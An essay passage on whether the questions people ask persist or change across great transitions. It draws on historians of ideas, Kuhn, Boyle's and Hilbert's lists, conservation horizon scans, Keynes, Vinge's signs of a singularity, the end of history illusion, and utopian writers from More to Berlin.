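The polling method has changed too. *What Do You Think Is the Most Important Problem Facing This Country* (2017), a New York Times article, reports that Gallup interviewed people in person until the late 1980s, then switched to the telephone. Some polls let people give more than one answer. Gallup also sorts the replies into groups, and how broad the groups are affects the result. The 86 per cent for February 2009 combines people who named jobs, prices, debt and the economy in general. If Gallup had combined all the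 wars and foreign threats of the 1960s in the same way, the Cold War years would look more uniform.

### Are any questions permanent?

Philosophers and historians have long disagreed about whether past thinkers were trying to answer the questions that people ask now. Many Oxford philosophers in the 1910s thought they were, and that Plato, Hobbes and Kant had given different answers to one set of questions, so a reader could ask which of them was right. Collingwood (1939) disagreed in *An Autobiography*. He argued that Plato's theory was about the Greek city and Hobbes's was about the absolute monarchies of the seventeenth century, and that these were different things because people had changed their minds about what kind of society was desirable as well as about what was possible.

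Collingwood compared his opponents to a man who thinks the Greek word for a trireme, a warship with three banks of oars, means "steamer". When someone points out that Greek writers describe steamers badly, the man concludes that the Greeks had muddled ideas about steamers. Collingwood thought philosophers made the same mistake when they translated a Greek word as "ought" and then criticised the Greeks' theory of moral obligation.

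Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, took up this view in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). He held that to understand a text, a reader must know what its author was doing in writing it. For example, when Machiavelli wrote that mercenary armies undermine liberty, he may have been repeating a commonplace or attacking one, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone. Skinner concluded that there are no perennial problems in philosophy, only individual answers to individual questions. He therefore thought that people can't find solutions to their own problems in the classics and have to think for themselves.

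If Skinner is right, even next week's questions will be new, since every writer writes for a new occasion. His view is therefore less useful for arguing that a singularity would bring unusually new questions, because it doesn't distinguish large changes from small ones.

The political theorist Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, objects that Skinner confuses eternal problems, which would have no beginning or end, with perennial problems, which only have to last a long time. One can reasonably doubt that eternal problems exist, but historians need evidence to judge whether a given problem is perennial and can't rule it out in advance. Lamb also points out that Skinner accepts long continuities in Western moral and political thought. Some of Skinner's own historical work follows one idea of individual liberty through writers of different periods.

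Mark Bevir goes further in *Are There Perennial Problems in Political Theory?* and defends three senses in which a problem can be perennial. In the least controversial sense, a past author dealt with a problem that people today can think about. In the second, later writers who discussed that author also dealt with the problem. In the most controversial, many authors expressed beliefs relevant to the problem, whether or not they knew of one another. Justice is perennial in all three senses. Plato asked what it is, Aristotle criticised his proposals for a just city, and writers in China who had read neither discussed how rulers should treat their people.

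Bevir's first sense is easy to satisfy. Anyone can think about whether Perkins's signs of salvation were good ones, including people who would never ask that question themselves. Collingwood agreed that a modern reader can understand a past thinker's questions, and even judge how well he answered them, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. But their dispute is about understanding past questions. People may be able to understand something they could never have foreseen, like Mark Twain in Vinge's example.

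### Problems that a new theory removes or restores

According to Collingwood, people in the early seventeenth century saw that they could restate the old problems of physics in a form that experiment and mathematics could solve. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, examined such changes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists in a field normally share a paradigm, a model of successful research that guides their choice of problems. When they adopt a new paradigm, they may leave some old problems to another science or declare them unscientific, and problems that once seemed trivial may become central.

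Gravity is one of Kuhn's examples. Many seventeenth-century natural philosophers believed that objects can affect one another only by contact, so they wanted to know what pushes a falling stone towards the ground. Isaac Newton's theory gave the strength of the attraction but no mechanism, and he looked for one without success. By the middle of the eighteenth century most of his followers accepted attraction as a basic property of matter, and hardly anyone thought that science needed to explain it. In 1915 Einstein explained it as an effect of curved space and time. Kuhn observed that in this respect physicists had returned to problems more like those of Newton's predecessors.

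Some of the questions people ask after a great change may be old ones that they had given up. For example, eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another by supposing that all metals contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes when things burn. Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry removed phlogiston and left the resemblance unexplained. Anyone in 1800 who concluded that the question no longer needed an answer would have been wrong, because more than a century after Lavoisier, physicists explained one of the shared properties, shine, by the electrons that move freely inside metals.

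Other questions last through repeated scientific revolutions. Babylonian astronomers wanted to know where Mars would be in the sky on a given night. Ptolemy, Copernicus, Newton and Einstein had very different theories of what Mars is and why it moves, but astronomers could use any of them to answer that question, usually more accurately than with the theory before. Engineers still need the answer when they send a spacecraft there. Specific questions like this one can last, as well as vague ones.

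### One question at two levels

How much questions have changed depends on what counts as the same question. If a question is defined by its possible answers, even a small change in those answers makes it a new question. A merchant who asks which road to Augsburg is free of robbers is asking a new question once someone builds another road. By that standard, new questions have replaced nearly all the old ones. But if every question counts as a version of how to live well, perhaps people have always asked the same one.

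The four historical cases come out differently when the questions are a little more general.

| Case | Narrow question | What became of it | Broader question | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | How fast does the Earth move through the ether? | Dissolved | Does light need a substance to travel in? | Answered: no |
| Salvation | What signs show that God has chosen me? | Faded | What will happen to me when I die? | Still asked |
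| Kings | Which family has God appointed to rule? | Dissolved | When may people disobey their rulers? | Still asked |
| Climate | How much will carbon dioxide warm the Earth? | New | Have we brought this weather on ourselves? | Old |

Both columns are accurate, so a person can use the same history to argue that questions change completely or that they hardly change. The answer will depend on the choice of words unless there is a limit on how general the description can be.

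J. G. A. Pocock, another historian of political thought, suggested a test in 1962. As Alexander's *The Triumvirate of the Cambridge School* describes it, historians may write about past ideas at any level of abstraction if they can verify independently that the people concerned thought at that level. The broader questions in the table pass this test, since English clergymen preached about obedience to rulers in general and Puritans asked what would happen after death. Describing both groups as "seeking security in an uncertain world" would probably fail, because that is a modern summary, not something they asked.

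A further test is whether the answer to one question would satisfy the person who asked the other. If a clergyman of 1689 who couldn't decide about the oath had read a modern book that says governments rest on consent, he might have thought it wicked, but he would have recognised an answer to his question about when people may disobey. Wallington wanted to know whether he was damned, so he would have got much less from a book on managing anxiety, though it might have helped him to sleep.

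These tests leave some cases undecided. The Plymouth settlers wanted to know what they had done to bring on the drought. If someone had told them that people would one day change the weather by burning coal, they might have seen this as a partial answer. But they were also asking what God wanted from them, and they could not have learned that by measuring carbon dioxide.

As with the stone haulers' questions, the relevant level of detail depends on what someone wants to prepare for, so there is no single answer to whether people's questions have been replaced. New questions have replaced many of the narrow ones, but the broader ones have often lasted for centuries.

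### From the past to the singularity

The argument about future questions relies on limited historical evidence that great changes replace the questions people ask. In Robin Hanson's account, the great jumps in economic growth came with farming and industry. Farming began thousands of years before writing, so nobody knows what questions hunters asked or which of those questions farmers dropped. Industry is therefore the only one of these transitions with written evidence from before and after.

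The four cases also fit the pattern badly. Only climate change clearly resulted from industry. English people had largely stopped arguing about the divine right of kings before steam engines transformed the economy, and the churches of Massachusetts had begun to relax their rules a century earlier. Physicists abandoned the ether because of experiments and a better theory, long after industrialization began. These changes are good evidence that people's questions can change without a leap in technology, but not that a bigger leap brings a bigger change.

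Most of what people wrote has also been lost. Only seven of Sophocles' roughly 120 plays survive complete, and only seven of Wallington's fifty or so notebooks survive. The ancient books that remain are mostly ones that later copyists found useful or beautiful. Copyists had less reason to preserve a treatise on a question that no longer interested anyone, so the surviving books make the past look more like the present than it was. Ordinary people left far fewer writings than scholars did, which could have the opposite effect, because a farm labourer's questions, such as whether the grain would last until spring, may have changed much less than a theologian's.

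Collingwood argued that a historian can identify a past thinker's problem only by working back from the solution, so if the thinker failed, nobody can tell what the problem was. His claim is too strong. Physicists never found the Earth's speed through the ether, but we know they looked for it because Maxwell and others wrote the question down. Collingwood may still be right about cases where people left no such statement, and confused or half-formed questions are probably the most likely to disappear from history.

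Hindsight also affects the choice of examples. The ether is a striking example because people know how it turned out. Someone arguing that questions last could instead choose the position of Mars or the longitude of a ship. The labels can also change, as they did for gravity. If most people came to believe in predestination again, historians would stop calling Perkins's question faded.

A fairer test would start with questions recorded at the time. In the 1690s a London paper called the *Athenian Mercury* invited readers to send in questions on any subject and printed answers to thousands of them. A historian could draw 300 at random and ask several people to label each one as answered, dissolved, faded or still asked, at an agreed level of detail. Repeating this with newspaper advice columns from 1800, 1900 and 2000 would show whether questions have been disappearing faster as technological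 change has sped up. The people who wrote to newspapers were not typical, but nobody would have chosen their questions with hindsight.

Even a complete record of past questions could not show what people would ask after a singularity. The people who asked the broad questions all grew old and died, lived under rulers of some kind and depended on the weather for food, and these conditions may be why the questions have lasted. If a singularity changed one of these conditions, for example by letting people live as long as they liked, the record would contain no precedent for it, and people might stop asking a question that had survived every earlier change.

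## How well did earlier people anticipate later questions?

Some people wrote down in advance what they expected to happen or hoped to find out. Their lists are a fairer test of foresight than cases that historians pick with hindsight, but readers often confuse predictions of what will happen with predictions of what later people will want to know or have to decide. For example, someone in 1900 could have predicted that most families would own a car without anticipating the question of where to park all those cars.

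### Two ways to keep score

Forecasts are easy to score if they have dates and probabilities. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability p gets (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who says 80 per cent gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25 every time, which any useful forecaster should beat on average.

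A list of predicted questions should be scored on both survival (the share of its questions that are still important later) and coverage (the share of important later questions that it includes). Suppose someone in 1926 listed 50 questions for the next century, historians agree on 200 important questions that people ask in 2026, and 30 questions are on both lists. The old list then scores 60 per cent on survival but only 15 per cent on coverage. The argument about the singularity depends mostly on coverage, because it is about questions that nobody today would think of listing. Reviewers usually measure only survival, because they can do that with the old list alone.

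A list can also score well because people followed it. If a funding body publishes 50 questions and then pays scientists to study them, scientists will still be asking those questions ten years later, whether or not anyone foresaw anything.

### Robert Boyle's wishes

In the 1660s, the chemist Robert Boyle listed 24 things he hoped science would achieve (*Robert Boyle's list of scientific projects*). They include longer life, new teeth for old people, flying, a reliable way to find longitude, and varnishes that release perfume when rubbed. The Royal Society's *Robert Boyle’s astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010), which announced an exhibition of the document, describes the items as both hopes and forecasts. History News Network's *Robert Boyle's prophetic scientific predictions from the 17th century go on display* claims that all but a few have come true.

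That score is too generous. Boyle gave no dates or probabilities, and most items are only a few words long, so a reader can match them to almost any later invention. Both accounts credit him with organ transplants because he wrote of curing diseases "at a distance or at least by Transplantation". In the medicine of his time, transplantation could mean moving a disease from the patient into an animal or a plant. The item before it, the cure of wounds at a distance, probably refers to a similar remedy, a powder that healers put on a bloodstained bandage instead of on the wound. Modern readers have mistaken an old idea for a modern one, like Collingwood's man who thought that a trireme was a steamer.

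Some of the wishes are easier to judge. Navigators could find their longitude reliably by the end of the eighteenth century. Chemists no longer look for the alkahest, a liquid that was supposed to dissolve anything. Nautilus, a science magazine, counts longer life as a success, since the average lifespan in Boyle's day was only in the mid-thirties, but suggests that Boyle may really have wanted an elixir. The average was so low largely because many children died. In a Royal Society (2010) blog post, the writer doubts the value of teaching people to swim under water like fish and admits never having thought about perfumed varnish.

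Most of Boyle's wishes express concerns people still have, such as illness, pain and old age, but he didn't list the questions that would follow if the wishes came true. Longer lives have led governments to ask who should pay for thirty years of retirement. Boyle could have asked that, because Dutch towns already sold annuities, which pay the buyer an income for life. He could also have asked how high above a house its owner's rights extend, a question people raised after aircraft were invented. He missed these questions because he was thinking about how to get what he wanted rather than what people would do once they had it.

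### Hilbert's problems

The mathematician David Hilbert presented ten unsolved problems at a congress in Paris in August 1900 and published a list of 23. Some were precise, while others were closer to research programmes. Mathematicians have since settled many of the precise ones, though not always as he expected.

In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a procedure that could determine whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = 25 has one, because 9 + 16 = 25, but x² + y² = 3 has none. His request presupposed that such a procedure exists. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that it doesn't, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The proof required an exact definition of a procedure, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had supplied in 1936 while working on another of Hilbert's questions.

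A list of open problems can miss a later question because its author didn't think it important enough or because he lacked the concepts to ask it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems. Only one of them, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, had been on Hilbert's list of 1900. Another is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Hilbert could have included it, because physicists had known the equations since the 1840s. But he couldn't have asked whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, because that question depends on the 1936 definition of computation.

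Hilbert also helped to determine which questions later mathematicians worked on. Solving one of his problems could make a mathematician famous, and Hermann Weyl later wrote that anyone who did so joined the "honors class" of the profession. The problems might have stayed important without the list, but there is no way to test this. The one-in-seven figure also comes from a very small sample, and the institute's advisers chose problems for a prize rather than listing everything mathematicians wanted to know.

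### A hundred questions about conservation

Conservation scientists have tested their own questions more systematically. Sutherland, Adams and colleagues looked for the questions whose answers would most improve conservation (*One hundred questions of importance to the conservation of global biological diversity*, 2009). They gathered 2,291 suggestions from 761 people, then cut them to 100 by voting and at a two-day workshop. They hoped the list would guide researchers and funders, so they meant to influence what people asked.

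Nearly ten years later, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, had 222 scientists and practitioners each rate the relevance of ten randomly chosen questions from the list. They also counted review articles published since 2009 as a rough measure of how much researchers had worked on each question. They assessed 6,934 of the 23,611 reviews their searches returned, judged 2,142 pertinent, and estimated about 53 pertinent reviews per question.

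Researchers had tended to write more about questions that people rated highly, but the correlation was weak (0.29, where 1 is a perfect match). Twenty-one questions had above-average relevance but relatively few reviews. Many of these were about rivers and lakes, how society affects people's treatment of nature, or whether conservation projects work.

By July 2016 other publications had cited the list 229 times, 70 of them to justify research on one of its topics. The estimated 53 reviews per question add up to about 5,300, so the list probably didn't prompt most of them, though funders may have used it without anyone citing it. Jucker and colleagues couldn't tell whether researchers study the most pressing problems or come to think that the problems they study are pressing. The survey also couldn't measure how well the list covered the questions conservationists were asking in 2016, because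 people rated only the questions on the list and nobody compared it with a new one.

People gave higher ratings to topics they knew well. They knew least about the questions on new technology and rated them least relevant, even though drones and genetic tools were already spreading in conservation. Any panel that votes on future questions may have the same bias, because the newest questions are the least familiar.

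### Searching for what nobody has noticed

Horizon scans are meant to correct this bias by looking for issues that most experts haven't heard of. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, trace the first global conservation scan to President George W. Bush's 2006 announcement of a programme to promote biofuels. The announcement surprised conservationists, who discussed the programme's possible harm to nature only much later. The scan's organisers thought they could have foreseen the issue if they had been looking.

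Looking for future issues changes what people choose. Kark, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation*, sorted the results of priority-question exercises and horizon scans by subject. Climate change appeared in 20 of the 100 global questions of 2009 and in 7 of the 15 topics in the first global scan. Ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, appeared in 18 of the questions but in none of those 15 topics.

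The first scan, in 2009, included microplastics and synthetic meat. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) looked at how all 15 topics had fared in scientific journals and the news. Five had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had a small effect and three hadn't emerged. Eleven topics with moderate or widespread effects is a good result, since the organisers chose the topics because few people knew about them. But several of the reviewers had helped to run the scans, and growing coverage measures attention to a topic rather than its importance.

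A better test would also follow the issues that the scanners rejected. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues report in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* that 26 participants canvassed about 700 people, submitted 96 issues and chose 15 by vote. If the rejected issues turn out to matter as much as the chosen ones, the voting did not help identify the important ones. The organisers presumably still have the lists of rejected issues from earlier years, so they could run this test now.

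The 2026 article's review of the 2016 scan shows how easily a general topic can count as a correct prediction. The 2016 scan included artificial superintelligence, which the 2026 article describes as having developed rapidly. Its evidence is programs that identify species and analyse images and sound recordings, which are useful but far from superintelligent. The article does identify a question raised by these programs, whether money will move to large organisations that can work remotely, at the expense of local people with field skills.

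A horizon scan can also identify an event but miss the question it leads to. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, a South African team's 2020 scan named the risk of diseases that pass from animals to people. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* acknowledges that the team hadn't considered how a pandemic would affect conservation. When tourists stopped travelling, many African reserves lost the income that paid their rangers.

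### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000, including two-way pocket phones and programmed dreams. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the cost of computing, which had fallen steadily for decades and so made the field's future easier to extrapolate.

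These results cover only Kahn and Wiener's predictions about inventions. Someone who correctly predicted pocket phones might never have wondered whether schools should ban them or police should be allowed to track them.

Even the scores for inventions are less informative than they seem. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Most forecasts were too vague to check or didn't include probabilities. He could also rarely compare them with a simple method, such as assuming that present trends will continue. Without that comparison, a score of 80 per cent could reflect either skill or easy predictions. Questions are even harder to grade, because judges may disagree about what a vague question anticipated.

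### Keynes's grandchildren

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic possibilities for our grandchildren*, made forecasts a hundred years ahead, to 2030, and named the questions he expected people to face. He first gave the essay as a talk in 1928 and published it in October 1930, at the start of the Great Depression.

In 1930, Keynes expected living standards in the more advanced countries to be four to eight times as high after a century, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Output per person in both Britain and the United States is now more than four times its 1930 level. His forecast succeeded even though he had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began in 1939, and world population has quadrupled since 1930.

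Keynes is better known for the fifteen-hour week. In *Revisiting Keynes*, a book of economists' responses to the essay, Pecchi and Piga present it as a forecast that people in 2030 would not work more than fifteen hours a week. Keynes's wording was more cautious. He thought people would still want some work to be content, and suggested that three-hour shifts might be a way to share out what was left. But he did expect far shorter hours than people work now. A full-time worker in Britain works about 36 hours a week, down from about 47 in 1930.

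Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* notes that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and blames the distribution of income, because well-off people have taken most of the gains since then. This can't be the whole explanation, since many well-paid people could afford to work less and choose not to. Someone on an average wage today could earn the average income of 1930 in less than twelve hours a week. Keynes was therefore roughly right about what would be possible but wrong about what people would want.

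Keynes had the concepts to anticipate this. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have from needs they feel only because they want to be above others, and he accepted that the second kind might have no limit. He still concluded that the economic problem was not "the permanent problem of the human race". He thought the permanent problem would be how to use freedom from economic worry "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

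Most people do not yet face Keynes's question of how to spend their time once they no longer worry about money. Americans still often name the economy when Gallup asks about their country's biggest problem. People do ask how to spend free time, especially when they retire, but it has not become their main question.

Keynes did much better at anticipating questions about "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He treated the question as temporary, but told his readers they would hear a great deal about it in the years to come. Ninety-six years later, economists and politicians are still asking how much technological unemployment to expect.

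### Questions that came before the technology

Philosophers sometimes imagine a device because it separates things that normally go together. In 1694 John Locke asked readers to suppose that a prince's soul, with all its memories, enters a cobbler's body. He thought the result would be the same person as the prince and answerable only for what the prince had done, although the neighbours would take him for the cobbler. Locke wanted to know whom it is just to punish, and he didn't need to explain how anyone could make the transfer.

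In 1775 the philosopher Thomas Reid asked in a letter what would follow if a person is just an arrangement of matter. If someone remade his brain from the same materials centuries later, would the new being be him? If someone made two or three such beings, would they all be him? In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that raises the same puzzle. A scanner on Earth records every cell in a traveller's body while destroying it, and a device on Mars builds an exact copy from new matter. Parfit then imagined a scanner that leaves the original traveller alive but with a damaged heart, so that he can talk to his copy and learn that he himself will die within days.

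Parfit concluded that being the same person matters less than most people think, and that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right mental connections to us. If people one day copy minds, they may well ask, as he did, whether a copy is the same person and whether that matters. But nobody has built the teletransporter he imagined, so nobody can yet say whether he anticipated what its users would ask. They might care more about which copy owns their house, or find the process as ordinary as waking up after an anaesthetic.

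In other cases, later technology has made an old question testable. In 1688 the Irish writer William Molyneux asked Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he suddenly gained it. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues reported a test with five young people in India who had been blind from birth until they had surgery. Soon after their operations they could match objects by touch alone or by sight alone, but they did little better than chance at picking out by sight an object they had just felt.

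René Descartes asked in 1637 whether a machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said in its presence, and he thought that none could. Chat programs now do this for millions of people every day. His answer was wrong, but engineers took his question seriously three centuries later.

Philosophers such as Locke and Parfit anticipated later questions because they could describe what a device would do without knowing how it worked. But their cases are famous partly because technology caught up with them, and nobody has counted the thought experiments about devices that were never built. The famous cases also all start with minds much like ours. If superhuman minds had no clear boundaries between one another, "Which of them is me?" might have no answer, and those minds might ask questions based on concepts that Locke and Parfit didn't have.

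### Vinge's symptoms

Vernor Vinge listed signs that would show whether the singularity was coming, which makes his view unusually easy to check. He gave some of them in 1993 and added others in his 1998 reply to critics.

| Sign | Year | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher-level jobs | 1993 | Well under way in programming |
| Lasting technological unemployment | 1993, 1998 | Not visible in the whole economy |
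| Radical ideas quickly become commonplace | 1993 | Nobody has agreed on a measure |
| Builders of large systems use biological methods | 1998 | Largely true |
| The best laboratories have no serious shortage of skilled people | 1998 | Not yet |

Vinge's best forecast was about software. In 1998, when most programmers wrote explicit instructions, he thought it would be a sign of the singularity if builders of very large systems turned to less predictable methods like those of biology. He thought that within ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems might be best described the way we describe animals. In 2012, a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells, won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Engineers now train such networks on examples, then run experiments to find out what they have learned.

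He also asked the question this would lead to, whether anyone would accept animal-like unpredictability in a system that lives depend on. He answered that people would if the system was very large and complex, and pointed out that they had long trusted their lives to dogs. Regulators now face a version of this question whenever a company wants to put driverless cars on the road.

Vinge's description of unemployment matches events less closely. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This may be an early stage of what Vinge described, but as the paper's title indicates, it hasn't spread to most workers. Skilled researchers also remain scarce. In 2025, AI companies reportedly offered some of them pay packages worth more than 100 million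 dollars.

Vinge also described signs that would suggest no singularity was coming. In 1993 he suggested that, in that case, hardware might start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly around 2004, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. In 1998 he imagined a law under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power, roughly the pattern Thompson and colleagues later found. Some of his signs for and against a singularity have therefore appeared together.

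A sign is evidence for a singularity only if it is more likely when one is coming than when one isn't. Suppose skilled work has a 90 per cent chance of being automated if a singularity is coming and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing that automation then multiplies the odds of a singularity by 1.5, which would raise a one-in-three chance to about 43 per cent. Vinge never gave such probabilities, and several of his signs could have the same cause, such as cheaper computing, so multiplying the odds separately for each sign could count the same evidence more than once.

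Vinge's 1993 essay also came close to a question people now ask about startling pictures, which is whether they show something that really happened. Vinge had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once anyone could produce spectacular pictures with ordinary technology. Anyone can now do that, and illustrators do worry about their work.

### The end of history illusion

People who expect their concerns to stay the same may overlook questions they could have thought of. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson looked for such a bias in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), studies of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. The researchers recruited most participants through the website of a French television programme.

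"The End of History Illusion" (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) asked some participants how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. It compared the predictions of 28-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 38-year-olds, because both groups were describing the years between 28 and 38. At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older said they had. Older people reported less change than younger people did, but they also underestimated how much they would change.

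In one experiment, participants said they would pay an average of 129 dollars to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of 80 dollars to see their favourite band of ten years ago perform now. The researchers attributed the extra 61 per cent to people's assumption that their tastes will last.

Most participants answered only once, so the gap could come from errors in memory rather than prediction if 38-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed. To check this for personality, Quoidbach and his colleagues used an American study that had measured the same people about ten years apart. The measured changes were close to those their own participants remembered, which suggests that the error was in the predictions.

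A gap can also appear without any illusion. Suppose a woman is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less outgoing over ten years. Her best single guess is that she will stay the same, but she will change by a point either way. If researchers average the sizes of changes and ignore their direction, people like her will seem to underestimate change even though they are rational. The researchers could avoid this by asking people how likely they think each amount of change is. The concert prices have a different weakness. People may offer less to see an old favourite band just because they have already seen it or its members have aged.

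Later studies suggest that the effect varies. Haas and Omura (2022) found it smaller in Japan than in the United States. Harris and Busseri (2019), using data on Americans over nearly two decades, questioned whether it applies to life satisfaction, since people tend to expect more improvement there than they get.

The study also covers people's own lives over ten years, whereas Boyle and Keynes were writing about people not yet born. A forecaster who predicted her own future tastes perfectly could still be wrong about what those people would care about. But she has to start from some idea of what people want, and the easiest one to use is what she and her friends want now. Keynes, for example, described the fear of too much free time largely by pointing to the wives of well-to-do men in his own country.

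## Is utopia a fixed end state?

People who describe an ideal future usually start from what is wrong with the present. Their reasoning runs:

1. These are our problems.
2. A perfect future would solve them.
3. So we know what a perfect future would be like.

The conclusion follows only if solving the problems creates no serious new ones, and if the people who live afterwards judge their world by our standards. In the 1920s refrigerators contained poisonous gases, which sometimes leaked and killed people in their sleep. Someone imagining the perfect refrigerator in 1925 would have wanted a safer gas, and around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which are much safer to have in a kitchen. In 1974 two other chemists warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet light.

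Standards can change as well. George Orwell wrote in 1943 that most inventors of utopias were like a man with a toothache who thinks happiness means not having one. When the pain stops he is delighted, but a month later he hardly thinks about his teeth and wants other things.

### More's island and Bellamy's Boston

Thomas More invented the word "utopia" for a book he published in 1516, when England hanged thieves and landowners were fencing off common land to graze sheep. On his imaginary island nobody owns property, so there is little to steal, and everyone works six hours a day. Its 54 cities have the same language, customs and laws, and are nearly identical.

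Scholars disagree about how seriously Thomas More meant *Utopia*. Readers today tend to notice that his islanders keep slaves to slaughter their animals and do the heavy work in their kitchens, which More treats as ordinary. The island solves the problems of 1516 but fails by a later standard. But More did leave room for improvement. His islanders pray that if any better form of society exists, God will show it to them.

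In *Looking Backward* (1888), a novel by the American writer Edward Bellamy, a rich young man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000. The nation now owns all industry and pays everyone the same. The visitor asks how people solved the labour question, meaning the strikes and poverty of his own day. His host answers that nobody knows of such a question any more and that it couldn't arise. Workers have no private employers left to fight, and Bellamy doesn't replace the labour question with a comparable one. Congress passes hardly any laws because the nation has settled its disputes for good.

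The host's daughter then plays the visitor some live music over a telephone line. The visitor says that if his contemporaries could have had unlimited perfect music at home at any time, they would have thought human happiness complete and stopped trying to improve anything. Millions of people now have this for a few pounds a month, but they still try to improve things, and musicians ask how anyone can live on what streaming companies pay. Bellamy himself expected progress to continue after 2000, and a preacher in the novel says that humanity has only begun to develop its higher faculties.

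### Wells's moving utopia

H. G. Wells (1905) complained in *A Modern Utopia* that earlier utopias never changed, with one healthy and virtuous generation following another just like it until the gods grow weary. He doubted that anyone could stand a month of the constant public virtue that More had planned. He argued that, since Darwin, a utopia had to be "not static but kinetic", a hopeful stage that leads to a long series of further stages.

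Wells gave himself less freedom than earlier writers. He kept people as they are, with their present passions and uncertainties, and he kept diseases, bad harvests and sudden disasters. In his chapter on failure, he accepted that even in utopia some people will succeed and others fail, and that a state can only make the struggle more humane.

Wells's best argument is about the perfect scientific language that a reformer of his time might have wanted for utopia, with one exact and permanent meaning for each word. Such a language, he argued, would require people to have found the final set of concepts already. Each stronger light, he wrote, pierces foundations that had seemed solid and "reveals fresh and different opacities below". The same difficulty applies to any detailed plan of the distant future, since its author has to write it in the words available today.

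A society that keeps changing still needs rules about who may change it. Wells gave the vote only to a voluntary order he called the samurai, whose members may not drink, smoke or gamble, so his utopia changes in whatever way they prefer, which could be for the worse. The historian Morton (1952) argued in *The English Utopia* that Wells wrote so many utopias that none of them can have convinced him. Morton meant this as a criticism, but Wells believed that no design was final, so he had good reason to keep writing new ones.

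### Popper on blueprints

Karl Popper objected to designing a whole society at all. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he contrasted utopian engineering, which works towards a blueprint of the entire society, with piecemeal engineering, which tackles one evil at a time and watches for mistakes. Popper (1948), in *Utopia and Violence*, argued that blueprints lead to bloodshed. A blog post, *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018), reconstructs the argument from three assumptions, which come to this:

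1. People have different ultimate aims, so they disagree about what utopia is.
2. Some of these aims conflict.
3. Reason can't settle which ultimate aims are right.
4. So people who are determined to build one utopia have to suppress those who want another.

Premise 3 is too strong. Many slaveholding societies came to reject slavery partly because people argued about it. The conclusion also applies only to plans that include everyone, whether they agree or not. The founders of the first kibbutzim, farming communities in Palestine that shared all their property, didn't have to fight anyone who preferred to own a shop, because such people didn't join.

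Popper's 1945 book contains another argument, which doesn't depend on violence. Rebuilding a whole society takes generations, and the ideal may change during that time. If the grandchildren no longer want what their grandparents began, the sacrifices will have been for nothing. The planners could prevent this only by stopping people from changing their minds, which would be a form of lock-in. Superhuman machines might shorten the rebuilding from a century to a year, so that the planners could live in the society they designed, but their grandchildren would still have to live in a society designed to suit other people.

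### Berlin on values that conflict

Popper worried about people who disagree, while Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, thought that even one person's values can't all be satisfied together. According to Reason's *Conflict of Visions*, Berlin found three assumptions behind the Western belief in an ideal world: every moral and political question has one true answer for everybody, people can discover these answers, and the answers are all compatible.

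Berlin (1988) argued against the idea of a perfect whole in which all good things coexist, in *On the pursuit of the ideal*, a prize address he gave in Turin. In the version he published in a book, *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he calls such a whole "conceptually incoherent" as well as unattainable. The Great Ideas (2022) reprints some of his examples. Justice isn't fully compatible with mercy, or spontaneity with careful planning, and learning that he has an incurable disease doesn't make a man happier.

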